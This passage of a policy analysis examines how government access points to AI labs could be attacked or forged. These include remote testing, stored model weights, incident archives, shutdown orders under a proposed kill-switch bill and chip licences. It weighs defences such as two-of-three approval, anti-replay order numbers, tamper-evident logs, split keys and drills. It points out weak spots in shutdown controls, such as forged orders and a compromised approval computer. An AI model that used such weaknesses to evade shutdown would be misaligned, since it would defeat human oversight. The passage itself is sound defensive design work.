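| Remote testing of an AI model | Government tester | Yes | Every lab whose models the tester can reach | Not from the lab | The lab can watch the account and close it | Question the model |
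| Government copy of model weights | Government agency | Not if the copy is offline | Every lab with weights in that store | Possibly, even from the lab | Theft may go unnoticed and is permanent | Run, study and alter a copy |
| AI incident reports | Government agency | Inbox yes, archive only if online | Every lab that reports | Contents are usually confidential | Theft may go unnoticed; fixing the faults limits the harm | Read |
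| Shutdown order under Lieu's bill | The lab has the switch; the secretary gives the order | A forged order could arrive remotely | One lab, or all of them if the intruder is inside CISA | No | Obvious at once; the lab can restart the model | Stop |
| Location check on chips | Operator of the servers | Yes | Every chip owner in the register | No, but the register is sensitive | An owner can dispute a false location; theft is permanent | Read locations |
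| Usage reports from chips | The chip signs; several parties set the rules | Yes | One device, or all of them if the rule keys leak | No | Inspectors may find tampering | Read; in some designs, stop |
| Licence for chips | Licence issuer | Yes, or by storage device | Every owner who needs its licences | No | A refusal is obvious, a forged licence may not be | Let chips run or let them stop |

An access point is most worrying when it stores several companies' secrets, can be reached over a network, and lets an intruder read them without disturbing anything. The FBI's surveillance network meets all three conditions, as would an online archive of AI incident reports. A shutdown order is very different, because the lab's staff have to act on it and everyone can see the result.

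### Hidden taps and visible shutdowns

Lawful taps are kept secret, which also makes illegal ones harder to detect, whereas a model's users would notice if it were shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require the secretary of homeland security to tell Congress about each order, including which company received it and why, according to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives. A forged order would therefore probably be discovered within hours, when the secretary's office denied sending it.

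A slight slowdown would be harder to spot. The suspension of a single account would be too, because the customer might assume the lab had its own reasons.

Mistakes also differ in how long they last. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a 2019 report on dividing control of cryptographic keys, suggests measuring secrecy by the probability that a secret never leaks, because a leak can't be undone. It suggests measuring availability by the proportion of time that a service works.

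Model weights are a secret in this sense, and a running model is a service. A false order that stopped the model for two hours would still leave it available for about 99.98 per cent of the year. In most cases a lab should risk an occasional false shutdown rather than a second copy of its weights.

### Many carriers and few labs

CALEA covers phone companies and broadband providers across the country, and Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine of them. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and six signed the White House accord. A government could inspect each of these labs closely, agree with each one on a private way to confirm orders, and know the responsible staff by name, which it could hardly do with every carrier.

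The small number of frontier labs also has a disadvantage, because a break-in at one agency that oversees them all could expose nearly the whole industry.

Carriers' staff also handle wiretap orders routinely, so they know what a genuine one looks like. A lab might go years without receiving a shutdown order, and the employee who gets one may never have seen one before.

### Two approvers out of three

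Lieu's bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after consulting two other officials, who could not block it. Congress could instead require approval from any two of three people, such as the secretary, another cabinet member and a judge. The figures below are invented to illustrate the effect of this change.

Suppose that an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of controlling any one approver's account, and that the three chances are independent. A false order needs at least two of the accounts:

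- exactly two: 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 = 0.001176;
- all three: 0.02³ = 0.000008.

The total is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if one approver is enough. Now suppose that officials can reach each approver 95 per cent of the time, again independently, and that everyone they reach agrees to a justified order. The chance of getting at least two approvals is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³, or about 99.3 per cent. The rule therefore makes false orders less likely and genuine orders more likely to succeed. Other rules improve one at the expense of the other:

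| Approvals needed | False order succeeds | Genuine order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The only approver | 2% | 95% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 99.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 99.3% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 85.7% |

These results depend heavily on the approvers' risks being independent. Suppose each approver still has a 2 per cent risk, but half of it comes from a flaw in login software that all three use. An attacker who exploits the flaw gets all three accounts, and the chance of a false order rises to about 1.03 per cent. Requiring two approvals then cuts the risk only by about half, rather than to a seventeenth. If the whole 2 per cent came from the shared flaw, the extra approvers would give no protection.

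NIST recommends differences in suppliers, operating systems and locations, among other things, to make a shared failure less likely. These differences cost money because somebody has to maintain and patch several systems instead of one. They also don't help against planted evidence, which could deceive three honest officials as easily as one unless at least one of the three had another source of information.

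Requiring two of three approvers protects less as time passes, because hidden intrusions can accumulate. Suppose each account has a 2 per cent chance every month of falling to an intruder who then stays hidden. After a year, the chance that a single approver is compromised would be about 21.5 per cent, and the chance that at least two of three are compromised would be about 11.9 per cent. After 35 months, each account would be more likely than not to be compromised, and the two-of-three rule would be worse than a single approver. NIST's report warns of this effect, and its remedy is to replace keys and restore systems to a clean state at regular intervals, even without any sign of a break-in. This takes work, and a botched replacement could lock out an approver during an emergency.

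The calculation also leaves out the computer at the lab that counts the approvals. An intruder who controls it doesn't need any approver. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* that dividing control may increase the attack surface, partly because the components need new channels to communicate. For shutdown orders, each approver could sign with a separate key, so the lab could see who had approved and call them back.

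### Leaving the last step to the company

CALEA and Lieu's bill both leave the last step to the company's staff, so an intruder in a government network can't take direct control. This also adds delay and makes the government depend on a company that might be slow, unprepared or unwilling.

Local staff can still make mistakes or have their accounts stolen. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes controls that stop an employee acting alone from changing software or reaching user data without proper authorisation. The controls work the same way whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of an account or received access by accident. Requiring a second employee to confirm a shutdown would give a lab similar protection, but the rule could fail at night if only one person was on duty.

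Google's guide to security engineering says the company enforces such rules with a proxy, an intermediate server that checks and records each command. The target system accepts commands only from the proxy, so an administrator cannot go around it. This would suit a lab's shutdown control, but the proxy would become an attractive target, and the lab would need another way to stop the model if the proxy failed. More broadly, Google aims to replace direct human access to its live systems with tools that make predictable changes. It acknowledges that this requires extensive automation and resilient approval systems, which a young AI company may not have.

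Orders also need protection against reuse. Each chip licence that O'Gara and colleagues describe names one device and carries a number higher than the last, so the chip rejects old licences and those meant for other chips. A shutdown order could similarly carry a serial number, the name of the model and an expiry time. An intruder who copied a genuine order could not then resend it a year later. This would take little effort, though the lab and the government would have to keep matching records of the numbers.

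### Logs that the operator cannot alter

The intruders in Greece and those in American networks both interfered with logs, so a record is most useful if the people and machines it describes cannot change it. Bates, Butler and colleagues designed such a record for CALEA systems in *Accountable Wiretapping*. Judging from the product manuals they could find, the existing systems logged little. This was partly deliberate, because a full log would let a dishonest technician list every past and present tap.

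Their design adds one device at the carrier, which encrypts a copy of each record the carrier sends to an agency and passes it to an outside store. The company that runs the store cannot read the records or work out how many taps exist. A court can check the records of a tap it authorised for any that are missing, altered or from outside the permitted dates. An accountant can learn only totals, such as the number of taps that began in March. If that number is higher than the number of orders, somebody has started a tap illegally.

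Bates and colleagues tested a prototype with call data from a large university and estimated that three ordinary PCs could keep the log for every CALEA wiretap in the United States, so the computers would cost little. A carrier would also have to install and maintain the extra device, and someone would have to run the outside store and manage the keys.

The design has important gaps. It covers only pen registers, though by the researchers' count these made up 98 per cent of American wiretap orders in 2008. The researchers said it would not prevent an attack like the one in Athens, where the intruders changed the switch itself. It records what taps collect but not who looks at the target list, so it would probably have missed the kind of theft that officials attributed to Salt Typhoon. Catching that would require a separate, equally well-protected record of everyone who opened the list.

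AI labs could keep fuller logs of government access than carriers keep of wiretaps, because testers usually don't need to hide their work from the lab. An outside body could hold a copy that neither the lab nor the government could change. It would have to protect the copy well, since the log might reveal which dangerous abilities the testers were examining.

### Separate stores and divided keys

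An agency can limit the damage from a break-in by keeping each lab's reports in a different system with different logins. The systems also need to run different software, because a single flaw in shared software would expose them all. Separating the reports slows the search for patterns, since an analyst who can see only one lab's reports will miss that another lab reported the same fault. A separate index of only incident dates and types would help, but attackers would have reason to steal that too.

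For the most sensitive files, an agency could encrypt the store and divide the key among several officials. NIST's report describes a method that can be pictured on graph paper. The key is a point's horizontal position, and each of three officials receives a different sloping line through that point. An official with one line learns nothing about the key, since the point could be anywhere along it, but any two officials can find the point where their lines cross. Real systems do the same with very large whole numbers.

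If the key to an archive were split among three officials so that any two could decrypt it together, an intruder with one official's share could not decrypt the archive. But once two officials have combined their shares to read a file, an intruder on the computer they are using can read it too. Officials would also need to find a colleague before they could open an urgent report, and if two of the three lost their shares, nobody could open the archive again.

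### Drills

A drill is the only practical way to replace the invented figures above with real ones. An agency could try to reach its approvers at random times, including weekends, to find out whether 95 per cent was realistic. The lab could test whether its staff recognised a forged order and time how long a shutdown took.

Full shutdowns are expensive to rehearse because they interrupt paying customers, and a badly planned one could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Google advises engineers to calculate the resources each feature uses and decide which features to keep running under any load. A hospital could similarly decide, before a drill begins, which tasks must move to another model. Labs could test the approval process often without touching the model, stop a small part of the service less often, and shut it down completely only on rare occasions.

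Frequent drills also give attackers an opportunity, because staff may assume an order is part of a drill and so obey a false one or ignore a real one. Each drill therefore needs its own authentication, and the lab needs a clear rule for ending the drill if a real emergency begins. The AI Kill Switch Act would give CISA 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down models, which could include such rules for drills.
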